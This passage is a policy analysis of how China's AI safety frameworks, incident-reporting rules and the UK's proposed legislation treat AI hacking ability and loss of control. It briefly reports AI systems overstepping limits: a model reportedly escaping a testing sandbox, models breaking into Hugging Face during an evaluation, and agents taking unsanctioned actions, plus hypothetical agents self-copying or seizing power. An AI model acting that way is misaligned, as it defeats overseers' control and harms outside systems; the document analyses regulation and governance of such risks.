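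TC260's advice on training data has the same gap. TC260 asks developers to exclude sensitive data about those four kinds of weapon, but not malicious code. This may be reasonable, because a model trained without any exploits would be worse at helping engineers repair their software, and it might still learn much of the skill of writing exploits from learning to program.

Developers, service providers and users all share responsibility for the technical measures, and the table does not assign any of them to one group. Version 1.0 does have separate guidelines for each:

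- Developers should regularly test their models' safety and security, using simulated environments among other methods, and write detailed reports. They choose what to test. The guidelines do not ask them to measure hacking ability.
- Service providers should monitor risks in real time, promptly report security incidents and vulnerabilities to the authorities, and reserve the right to cut off customers who misuse a service.
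- Users in key sectors, such as government departments and operators of critical infrastructure, should audit their AI systems, strengthen their network security, keep AI under human control and be able to switch quickly to manual methods.
- General users should take care not to become targets of cyberattacks.

The advice to providers is probably the most useful against criminals, because a provider can see how customers use its model and can close accounts. But it is loose by American standards. Illinois gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while "promptly" sets no specific deadline.

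Version 1.0 also proposes that the government register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a threshold, or that operate in specific industries. It gives no number for the threshold. The law firm DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) interprets this as a proposal for official assessment and approval before such systems go on the market. That goes further than the English text, which mentions only registration and a capacity for safety protection throughout a system's life. If China set the threshold, reasoning capacity could become a capability-based trigger for registration, though the proposal doesn't tie it to hacking.

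### What changed in version 2.0

TC260 and CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency response centre, released version 2.0 of the framework on September 15, 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, guided the work. Research organisations and leading companies helped draft it, according to the state newspaper article *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists Alibaba and Huawei among the contributors.

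| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent and application | Adds "derivative" risks, such as job losses and energy use |
| Open models | Flaws in a base model can pass to products built on it | Adds that criminals can more easily train "malicious models" |
| Weapons misuse | AI helps non-experts obtain weapons; includes cyber weapons | More detail on how weapons knowledge could escape control |
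| Loss of control | Last of the ethical risks | First principle in a new appendix, with emergency stop measures |
| Grading | Calls for grading AI systems, without levels | Three criteria and five levels of risk |
| Guidelines | Arranged by actor | Arranged by stage of a system's life |

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the overall structure stayed the same while each part gained detail. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says version 1.0 also included derivative risks, but that version has only two classes of risk. None of these accounts mentions a change to the entry on cyberattacks. The changes that matter most for cyber risk are in the parts of the framework around that entry.

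Version 2.0 of the framework warns about malicious models. A criminal could, for example, train a downloaded open-weight model to write malicious code without ever refusing. Sheehan and Singer describe version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The subject is pressing for China because its developers have released many open-weight models.

TC260 recommends better assessment of security flaws that spread from base models to the products built on them, a weak countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. It would help an honest company that has unknowingly built its product on a defective model, but it would not stop a criminal whose model works as the criminal intends. Like the single countermeasure for cyberattacks in version 1.0, it responds to a risk of misuse by protecting AI systems.

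The new guidelines contain more than 30 measures covering development, deployment, operation and use, according to Geopolitechs. The measures include checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities during deployment and keeping logs during operation. Logs could help police reconstruct an attack carried out through a commercial service, but not if the attacker runs a downloaded model on their own computer and turns logging off.

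### Weapons and loss of control

Version 2.0 gives the other extreme risks a more prominent place. It warns of losing control over "knowledge and capabilities" related to nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgment that modern models are trained on dual-use knowledge. Terrorists might get this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and passes them to the model along with the user's question.

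One countermeasure, which Version 1.0 already recommended, is to keep sensitive weapons data out of training. This does little to address the new concern about retrieval, because a system that looks up documents can find them whether or not the model was trained on them.

Sheehan and Singer's quotation from the weapons entry does not include cyber weapons, which version 1.0 had listed with the other kinds. The drafters may have moved them to another entry, or the quotation may be incomplete. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology who wrote a Chinese-language explainer of version 2.0, gave weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI, but not cyberattacks, as examples of the extreme risks that version 2.0 had brought into policy.

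The new attention to loss of control may do more to address hacking than the cyberattack entry does. In version 1.0, loss of control meant that an AI system might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself or try to seize power from humans. An agent that broke into other companies' servers to copy itself would fit that description. But version 1.0 paired this risk with emergency controls for AI in key sectors, which may not have covered an experimental agent in a developer's own laboratory.

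Version 2.0 of the framework puts human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI. It calls for people to make the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers" or a one-click control to be available in extreme situations. An operator could use these controls to stop an agent in the middle of an attack if it was still running on machines the operator controlled. The controls would not stop criminals who are using an agent and want the attack to continue. The autonomy part of California's definition also focuses mainly on unsupervised conduct, but China's framework has a separate entry on cyberattacks that recognises attacks directed by people.

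### Grading a model that finds vulnerabilities

Version 1.0 sorted risks by type and did not rank them by seriousness. Version 2.0 grades them on five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The grade depends on the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence, and the scale of use.

A teacher might use a model that is very good at finding vulnerabilities to check 30 students' practice programs on a computer with no outside connection. An electricity company might use the same model to search the control software of 400 substations and install repairs automatically.

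| Criterion | Classroom | Electricity grid |
|---|---|---|
| Application scenario | Exercises; a mistake wastes an afternoon | Critical infrastructure; a mistake could cause a blackout |
| Level of intelligence | High | High (same model) |
| Scale | 30 students | 400 substations |
| Plausible grade | Low or moderate | Major or extremely serious |

The grades in the last row are guesses, because a grader would first have to decide how to combine the criteria. As an example with invented scores from 1 to 5, suppose the classroom scores 1 for scenario, 4 for intelligence and 1 for scale. The average is 2, a moderate risk. If the grader uses the highest score instead, the classroom gets a 4, a major risk, solely because of the model's ability. If the grid scores 5, 4 and 4, it is a major risk by the average (about 4.3) and an extremely serious one by the highest score. SESEC and Sheehan and Singer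 report no such scoring system. They also don't give a test result that would count as high intelligence, a number of users that would count as large scale, or an amount of damage that would separate one level from the next.

Sheehan and Singer find the method "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it, so the energy and banking regulators could grade the same hacking ability differently. That may be sensible, since a blackout and a frozen payment system do different kinds of damage, but a developer selling one model to both industries would then have to deal with two different grades.

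The larger difficulty is that the criteria describe how someone has chosen to use an AI system, while misuse risk depends on what somebody else might do with it. If a student copies the classroom model and uses it to attack a hospital, the low grade for the classroom use will not have reflected that danger. A grader could account for this by considering how the model might be misused. The level of intelligence should then count for most, and the two uses would get much closer grades. Open-weight models are harder still to grade, because criminals can download them and use them in applications that nobody has assessed.

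Grading by use has an advantage for a skill that defenders also need. Under TC260's method, a regulator could concentrate on models used in substations and leave those used in classrooms alone, whereas Biden's definition classed a model as dual-use wherever it was running. The method seems well suited to accidents and to AI that operators deploy openly. It seems much less suited to cyberattack misuse, unless graders also consider who can get hold of the model.

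### From guidance to standards

The missing numbers could come from a standard on categorising and grading risks, which TC260 invited organisations to help write ten days after the release of version 2.0. SESEC lists a standard then in development as *Cybersecurity Technology – Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application*. The word "Application" suggests that the drafters meant to keep grading uses rather than models.

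Analysts mostly expect the framework to influence binding rules, though they differ on how quickly. After version 1.0, SESEC expected new Chinese standards to follow the framework's basic elements and future AI legislation to refer to it. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, but think China will turn its guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. By January 2025, four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry out the framework, and some were in effect by October.

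The standards that Sheehan and Singer cite as finished cover labelling of AI-generated content. Sheehan and Singer also observe that China's binding AI regulations have so far been motivated mainly by controlling politically sensitive content. Quick progress on labels is therefore fairly weak evidence of how soon TC260 will write a standard for hacking ability, which is also much harder to measure. Geopolitechs is more reserved in general. It describes the framework as a governance "toolbox" and says the CAC is in no hurry to issue new binding law and prefers to keep its influence through yearly updates.

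CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a translation of a Chinese national standard that took effect in November 2025. The translation notes that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry and the speed at which companies replace their models. The government issued the standard in April 2025, before version 2.0 of the framework existed, so it does not use the new grading method.

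Chinese researchers have written cyber thresholds outside TC260. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, also voluntary, as a model for developers to adopt. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), it has detailed thresholds for offensive cyber capability, biological threats and loss of control. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, signed a separate set of safety commitments.

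These thresholds concern a model's capabilities, which TC260's grading method handles least well. TC260 could use them to define its "level of intelligence" for hacking and leave scenario and scale to each sector's regulators. A model above the cyber threshold would then get a high grade even if it were used in a classroom, at least until someone showed that students could not use it elsewhere.

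## Why cyberspace regulators govern AI in China

TC260, which wrote China's AI Safety Governance Framework, is a cybersecurity standards committee. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which guided its work, started out as an internet regulator. Both deal with AI because Chinese officials treat AI risk largely as part of *wangluo anquan*, a term usually translated as "cybersecurity" or "network security" but broader than either.

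### What *wangluo anquan* covers

*Wangluo* means network, and *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate attack). CSET's translation of China's national standard for generative AI services uses "safety", although the standard's own English title uses "security". The Chinese title of TC260's AI framework also contains *anquan*. A Chinese official can therefore call a chatbot's errors, the theft of a model and an AI-assisted break-in *anquan* problems, and it seems natural to give all of them to the same regulators.

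The field also includes control of what people publish online. JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, notes that chapter 4 of China's Cybersecurity Law covers the management of online content as well as the protection of personal information.

Suppose a man uses a model to write thousands of posts about an invented scandal involving a Party leader, and publishes them from his own accounts. The Chinese government would treat this as a network-security matter, even though he has not broken into a computer, stolen data or disabled a service. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in the CAC's journal in September 2026 that hostile forces were using generative AI to "fabricate political rumors" cheaply and in large quantities. The posts might be defamatory under US law, but none of the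 US definitions of cyberattack risk would cover them.

### The agencies

The CAC oversees both TC260 and CNCERT, the national emergency response centre, according to Sheehan and Singer. CNCERT collects and analyses information about network threats. It used to do this for the industry ministry (MIIT), which gave it the task in a notice to telecom companies, *互联网网络安全信息通报实施办法* (2009).

The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and has regulated computer networks for longer than the CAC. Its Multi-Level Protection System ranks networks by sensitivity and by how much an intrusion could harm national security, and requires stronger protection for higher ranks. The system was about ten years old when the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017, and DigiChina's *Translation* (2020) describes a lasting tension between the two regimes. The police also enforce the Cybersecurity Law. A draft penalty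 guide from the Beijing Public Security Bureau, *北京市公安局网络安全管理行政处罚裁量基准（征集意见稿）*, sets out how officers should choose fines for companies that fail to protect their networks.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) supervises telecom companies and manufacturers. Its emergency plan for data breaches in those industries, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, has its own four grades of severity. A telecom company that loses customer data may therefore have to grade the same breach under two schemes.

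### The generative AI measures and their standard

In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies, including the public security and industry ministries, issued interim measures on generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must pass a security assessment and register before launching a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures don't cover a company that builds a model for its own use, regardless of the model's hacking ability.

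The national standard that CSET translated gives companies more detailed requirements. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the registration process, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to launch a service. CNCERT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it, along with DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies.

The standard's main numerical limits concern content. Developers must reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of a random sample is "illegal and unhealthy" information. At least 90 percent of a model's sampled outputs must contain none of the 31 types of risk the standard lists.

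This pass rate gives every failure the same weight. That is reasonable for measuring how often a chatbot produces banned content, but it works poorly for limiting hacking ability, because an attacker may need only one working exploit. A model could also pass by refusing harmful requests while remaining fully capable of carrying them out.

The standard does set some requirements for computer security in the narrower sense. Developers must regularly audit the code they build with, fix its vulnerabilities, and check their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). Like the framework's countermeasure for cyberattacks, these requirements mainly protect the model itself.

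### The Cybersecurity Law and the duty to report flaws

The Cybersecurity Law first mentioned AI in amendments that took effect in January 2026. The new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, developing ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. JETRO describes the article as a statement of principle that places no direct legal duty on companies. Like other network operators, AI developers must still protect their own networks under the law's older provisions.

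The duties to report software flaws are much more specific. Regulations on network data that took effect in January 2025 require companies that handle data to tell the authorities within 24 hours if they discover a vulnerability in a network product or service that threatens national security or the public interest, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*. Under separate rules from 2021, makers of network products must report vulnerabilities in their products to MIIT within two days.

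These duties become more important as AI gets better at finding flaws. In June 2026, the Chinese security company 360 announced Tulongfeng, a tool its founder described as China's version of Anthropic's Mythos. The company claimed that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, 105 of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed. Reuters could not verify the numbers, according to The Straits Times' *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If several companies ran such tools, the reporting rules could give the state a large and constantly updated list of unrepaired flaws. Officials could use the list to warn hospitals and power companies, but they could also pass it to military or intelligence hackers, although Beijing routinely denies conducting offensive cyber operations.

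### Severity grades for cybersecurity incidents

The CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on November 1, 2025. They sort incidents into four grades: general, relatively major, major and particularly major. An incident belongs to the highest grade for which it meets at least one threshold. Latham & Watkins gives the following thresholds for the top three grades.

| Harm | Relatively major | Major | Particularly major |
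|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens whose personal information leaks | More than 1 million | More than 10 million | More than 100 million |
| Direct economic loss | More than 5 million yuan | More than 20 million yuan | More than 100 million yuan |
| Complete outage of critical information infrastructure | More than 10 minutes | More than 1 hour | More than 6 hours |
| Outage of its main functions | More than 30 minutes | More than 3 hours | More than 24 hours |
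| People who lose essential services such as water or power | More than 100,000, or more than 30% of a municipality | More than 1 million, or more than 50% of a municipality | More than 10 million, or more than 50% of a province |

Critical information infrastructure means systems the country depends on heavily, such as power grids and payment networks. The table has no figures for deaths or injuries, which every US state definition of catastrophic risk includes. The top grade does cover the spread of illegal content, measured by reposts and views, according to Mondaq's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. If a hacker put a banned slogan on a government website, the number of people who saw it could raise the incident's grade.

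The reporting deadline depends on who runs the network. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour, central government bodies and their affiliates have two, and everyone else has four. For infrastructure incidents in the top two grades, the agency that receives the report must pass it to national authorities within another 30 minutes.

Lawyers disagree about which incidents companies must report. Latham & Watkins reads the deadlines as applying to all four grades of incident. However, article 4 of the measures, as translated in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, limits the duty to the top three. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) also limits it to those grades, and this seems the better reading.

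For example, suppose an attack costs a delivery company 30 million yuan and exposes the records of two million customers. The leak alone would make the incident "relatively major", but the financial loss raises it to "major". The company has four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office, which then has one hour to tell the CAC. If the company does not yet know the cause, it can send the basic facts first and add the rest within 24 hours. It must submit a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident.

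China's financial thresholds are far lower than California's. At about seven yuan to the dollar, the top grade starts at roughly $14 million and the duty to report at about $700,000. California's threshold of $1 billion is about 70 times the first figure and 1,400 times the second. California uses its threshold to describe a disaster that an AI developer should foresee, while China uses its thresholds to decide when the victim of an incident must report it. A low threshold makes sense for reporting because the harm has already happened and a report takes a few hours' work.

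The Chinese figures are harm thresholds for incidents, not models. The network's operator has to report an incident whether it was caused by a hacker, a software defect, a flood or an AI agent. If an agent broke into a hospital and shut it down for a day, the hospital would have to report, but the agent's developer would not unless its own network had suffered harm. Human supervision of the agent, which is important under California's law, would make no difference. The hospital's report would have to include leads on the likely attackers and the vulnerabilities they used, but the list of required contents doesn't cover whether they used AI. The CAC can ask for other information, so it could easily ask about AI use, though victims often wouldn't know the answer.

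### Official responses to Mythos and other capable models

Chinese officials have publicly treated highly capable American models as a threat to China's infrastructure. In his September article, Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and wrote that they marked a point at which AI was making it much easier to find vulnerabilities and develop malicious software. He listed this "disruptive upgrade" second among six AI risks, after political security. Stan (2026) notes in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* that Chen gave no example of an attack.

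Others worried about being left without similar tools. In June, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360 and a member of China's top political advisory body, warned of "one-way transparency" if Americans could scan Chinese systems with models like Mythos and Chinese companies had nothing comparable.

Regulators have concentrated on AI agents. In a May policy, the CAC, MIIT and the state economic planner named "operational loss of control" as a security risk and asked developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. On September 1, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems. Researchers said that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had bypassed the UK AI Security Institute's testing sandbox. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human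 control* (2026) also reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety.

TC260 then released version 3.0 of its framework on September 14, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists a CAC data and technology centre among the drafters. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI has made cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale, and that this is reshaping the balance between attack and defence. An appendix on managing agents recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and having a person approve high-risk actions. A criminal would leave out these safeguards, as with the emergency controls in version 2.0.

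The US government responded to Mythos by setting a classified threshold for hacking ability. No Chinese agency appears to have announced one. The CAC could not have used a threshold to control Mythos, because Anthropic runs the model on its own servers and the US government has restricted its export, but the CAC could apply one to Chinese models.

### Existing powers and the pull of content control

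The arrangement has clear advantages for regulating cyberattack risk. The House FRONTIER Act would create a new Under Secretary to oversee frontier AI, whereas the CAC already registers AI services, receives incident reports within hours, and supervises a standards committee and an emergency response centre. Its staff and the police also have years of experience with vulnerabilities and network intrusions. If the CAC decided to require a hacking test before launch, it could add one to an assessment that companies already undergo.

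Regulators who also police speech may spend most of their effort on speech. Content control has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far, and Sheehan and Singer add that China lags behind the US in evaluating frontier risks. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026), a South Korean commentary, argues that the American debate focuses on how powerful a model is, while China worries that AI could escape the order of the state and society. This contrast is slightly overstated, because version 3.0 of the framework also covers the disasters that worry Americans, as the commentary acknowledges.

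Some Chinese experts think the emphasis is changing. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory said that version 2.0 of the framework went beyond familiar topics such as "harmful content" to address humanity's long-term survival, according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025). But the framework is only guidance. Chen's decision to list political security first is weak evidence for or against a change in emphasis, since protecting the Party's rule is part of his ministry's job.

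The binding rules are better evidence, and so far they support the worry about content. They set exact thresholds for banned content in a model's outputs and for the damage an incident causes, but none for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Testing models' hacking ability at registration would partly close this gap, but it would miss models that companies never offer to the public unless the government also extended the 2023 measures to cover them.

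## The UK: cyber risk tested but not defined in statute

China has binding rules on AI services but no legal threshold for hacking ability. The UK has no such threshold either, and Parliament has not defined a frontier model, although the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed measurements of how well models hack. In 2024, Labour promised a law on the most powerful models. By late 2026 no such bill had appeared, and ministers were trying to add powers over AI developers to a bill about protecting essential services.

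### What the government expected in 2023

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched a discussion paper on frontier AI in a speech in October 2023, a week before the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety. He also announced an AI Safety Institute and said the UK would "not rush to regulate", according to NCC Group's *Global AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023).

The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI* defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. It sets no computing threshold and excludes narrow systems, so a program trained only for hacking would not count. It carries a disclaimer that it does not represent government policy.

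The paper describes four ways in which AI was already helping attackers:

- **Advice:** models could suggest techniques, criticise an attack plan or look up information about a target. This help was limited, because models often invented facts.
- **Saved time:** skilled attackers used AI to help write viruses that change over time to avoid detection.
- **Better deception:** criminals used AI to imitate the voices of people their victims trusted and to write persuasive phishing messages.
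- **New techniques:** AI could power malicious software that behaves harmlessly until it recognises its intended victim.

The government expected attacks to become larger and faster as AI replaced human effort, and thought human defenders would struggle to keep up. It thought AI systems might eventually carry out attacks on the internet by themselves, and was particularly concerned about systems that could copy themselves or keep improving their own exploits. This forecast was fairly bold in 2023, when AI agents often got stuck in loops, but it has held up well, at least in simulation. AISI has since watched several models complete a 32-step attack on a practice network.

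The government was much less sure whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It warned that defence might lag at first, because finding and repairing flaws automatically could require far more capable models than existed then. Such models now seem to exist. By October 2026, two government pilot schemes had used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in public systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Small charities with no security staff may not have benefited yet.

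The paper covers both cases that US drafters separate. It discusses AI help for human attackers under misuse, and hacking by an AI system under loss of control, as a way for the system to obtain money, computing power or access to critical infrastructure. It sets no minimum harm, and its examples range from disrupted hospitals to the distress caused by a fake kidnapping. That breadth is fine for deciding what to research, but a law with penalties would need a narrower definition.

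In findings reproduced in Job Market Monitor's *AI capabilities and risks in UK a discussion paper* (2023), the UK government ranked digital risks such as cyberattacks and fraud as the most likely to appear by 2025 and as having the highest impact.

### A testing body with no power over releases

In November 2023, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said the new institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test advanced systems, do safety research, and share information among governments, companies and the public.

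The institute's early tests were to cover four areas: capabilities that help malicious actors, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Cyber-criminality was the first example listed of malicious use. The tests for loss of control would check whether a model could deceive its operators or copy itself, so the institute could study an agent that attacks on its own as well as one that helps a criminal.

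The institute had little legal power to carry out its remit. The government said it was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. Developers would share information voluntarily.

The government's main argument for a public testing body was that AI companies did most of the testing themselves and outsiders could not verify the results. It added that only governments can run some national security tests, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Both points are convincing, but they also support compulsory access. If a company can refuse to let the institute test its model, the public still has to rely on the company's own results.

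Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, according to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025). The new name was meant to reflect a focus on risks with security implications. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among these risks, and reports that a criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

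Some critics saw the change as a retreat from safety. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. That was largely true for cyber risk, which the institute had tested for from the start. The link with the Home Office was new, but the institute gained no power to demand a model or delay its release.

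In July 2026 the government broke up the science and technology department that had housed the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* lists AISI and AI strategy among the responsibilities that moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across departments. Cybersecurity policy went to the culture department, according to SC Magazine UK. The officials who measure models' hacking ability therefore work in a different department from those responsible for the cyber bill. AISI still says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop and test ways of reducing them.

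### The missing frontier AI bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's legislative plans, repeated the promise in vaguer terms. The government has not introduced a bill to carry it out.

The King's Speech of May 13, 2026 did not mention a dedicated AI bill. DLA Piper concluded that the government had chosen to deal with AI through sector-specific reforms. The government also planned to update the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the UK's main hacking law. That act lets prosecutors charge anyone who breaks into a computer, with or without AI, but it does not require developers to assess what their models can do.

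Three weeks later, Lord Holmes opened a debate in the House of Lords on whether the UK needed an AI bill covering all sectors. Westminster Brief's *AI Regulation Bill* reports that he thought it did and criticised the government's "wait-and-see, voluntary" approach. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, agreed that the only question was when such regulation would come. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) records her citing that week's US executive order as one "compelling" developers to submit new models for review. But the order leaves participation voluntary, so it was a weaker precedent than she suggested.

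AI minister Kanishka Narayan defended voluntary testing in evidence to Parliament on July 8, but accepted that the government's approach could eventually include legislation. He noted that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI already gave AISI access to their recent core models before release. In August, he had still not ruled out compulsory testing, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). By then, OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and AISI had recorded agents taking unsanctioned actions in its own tests.

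eWeek also identifies a problem that the drafters of a testing law would have to solve. They could require a test of the model alone, or of an agent equipped with tools, passwords and network access. A test of the whole agent would be much more informative about cyberattacks, but a developer does not know every tool that its customers will add.

Pressure for a law grew in September. On September 4, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The government's AI update three days later listed no frontier AI bill. On September 14, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. On October 8, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still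 struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

#### A private bill on superintelligence

Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, drafted it. The bill would ban developing AI that can seriously damage UK security because it can subvert, bypass or disable human authorities, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Anyone who broke the ban could face a large fine or prison. The government would also have to seek a worldwide ban.

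This trigger is based on a model's capabilities and is very hard to meet. Hacking would count if a model could use it to take over critical infrastructure and lock the authorities out, a danger Sobel described to MPs. A model that helped criminals steal a billion pounds from banks probably would not meet the definition, because the police and regulators could still do their jobs.

The bill has little chance of becoming law, since private members' bills rarely pass without government support. Ministers do not think a ban is the right approach but left room for narrower national security measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

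### Why the cyber bill left out AI developers

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as hospitals, power companies and water suppliers, to protect their computer systems. It extends them to cover large data centres, companies that manage other firms' IT, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical. These organisations would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours.

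The bill is designed to protect likely victims of cyberattacks, whatever tools the attackers use. The minister who opened the Lords debate on July 14 cited Synnovis, which runs medical tests for hospitals. Criminals locked its files in 2024, delaying 11,000 appointments. If an AI agent carried out the same attack, a company like Synnovis might have to report it under the bill, but the agent's developer would not. China's incident-reporting rules divide responsibility similarly.

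Ministers defended the omission of AI developers. In a written answer in February, Baroness Lloyd of Effra confirmed that the bill did not specifically cover large language models or AI companies. A hospital that used a model would have to protect it from hackers, as it would any other software. She also argued that AI-driven attacks required "essentially the same" defensive practices as traditional ones, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

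Her argument is sound for a hospital, which should install updates and train its staff whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. But it does not show that developers should have no duties, because they, unlike the hospital, can test their models for hacking ability, add safeguards and close criminals' accounts.

The minister in the July debate gave a broader reason, saying "We regulate only where we must". A precise scope makes the rules easier to enforce, because each of the twelve regulators involved already knows its own sector. None was set up to judge a frontier model. The Earl of Effingham replied for the Conservative opposition that AI did not appear to feature in the bill at all (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*). Other peers complained of an "AI-shaped hole" (Howse, 2026, *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers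 warn*).

Members of both houses proposed ways to fill the gap. In February, Conservative MP Ben Spencer moved an amendment that would have made organisations report new kinds of failure involving machine learning, including failures they stopped before any damage occurred (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). Regulators would have learned more about AI incidents, but the reports would still have come from organisations that use AI and not from its developers.

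Sobel's amendment, published in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would have let regulations give ministers a last-resort power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an AI emergency. This power could stop an agent running in the UK, but it would be of little use against one running abroad, where many of the models that British companies use are run.

In the Lords, Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the bill regulates. In an explanation published by UK Parliament, she said she wanted to find out whether the existing definition already included large language models and chatbots. Her amendment would have brought AI companies into the bill, but mainly by requiring them to manage risks to their own networks and systems, so a company could secure its own servers and still sell a model that was very good at breaking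 into other people's.

### The government's change of course in October

Narayan announced on October 12 that the government would look at strengthening the cyber bill against AI-powered attacks and loss of control. This could include reporting serious incidents and near misses. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said. He also told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control, though he had no legal power to stop them.

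Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told ITPro that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She also said that incident reporting might apply only to the victims of attacks.

Her criticism was soon partly out of date. In mid-October, according to Smith's (2026) opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the government proposed a new clause for the cyber bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models, require developers to run tests, and penalise those that refused. Smith objects to the clause and complains that ministers introduced it so late that October 26 was likely to be Parliament's only real chance to examine it.

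According to Smith, a developer could be covered as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. Coverage would then depend on who relied on the model, rather than on a capability-based or outcome-based trigger. A modest model that an ambulance service used to dispatch vehicles might qualify even if it could not hack anything, while a model that was excellent at hacking might not qualify if only private security researchers used it. But the strongest general-purpose models have so many customers that most probably have at least one in an essential service.

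On November 18, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety. The committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten gaps, including undefined harms and risk thresholds, no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reporting, and no power to restrict or halt a release. Either the clause had not yet taken effect by then or the committee thought it inadequate.

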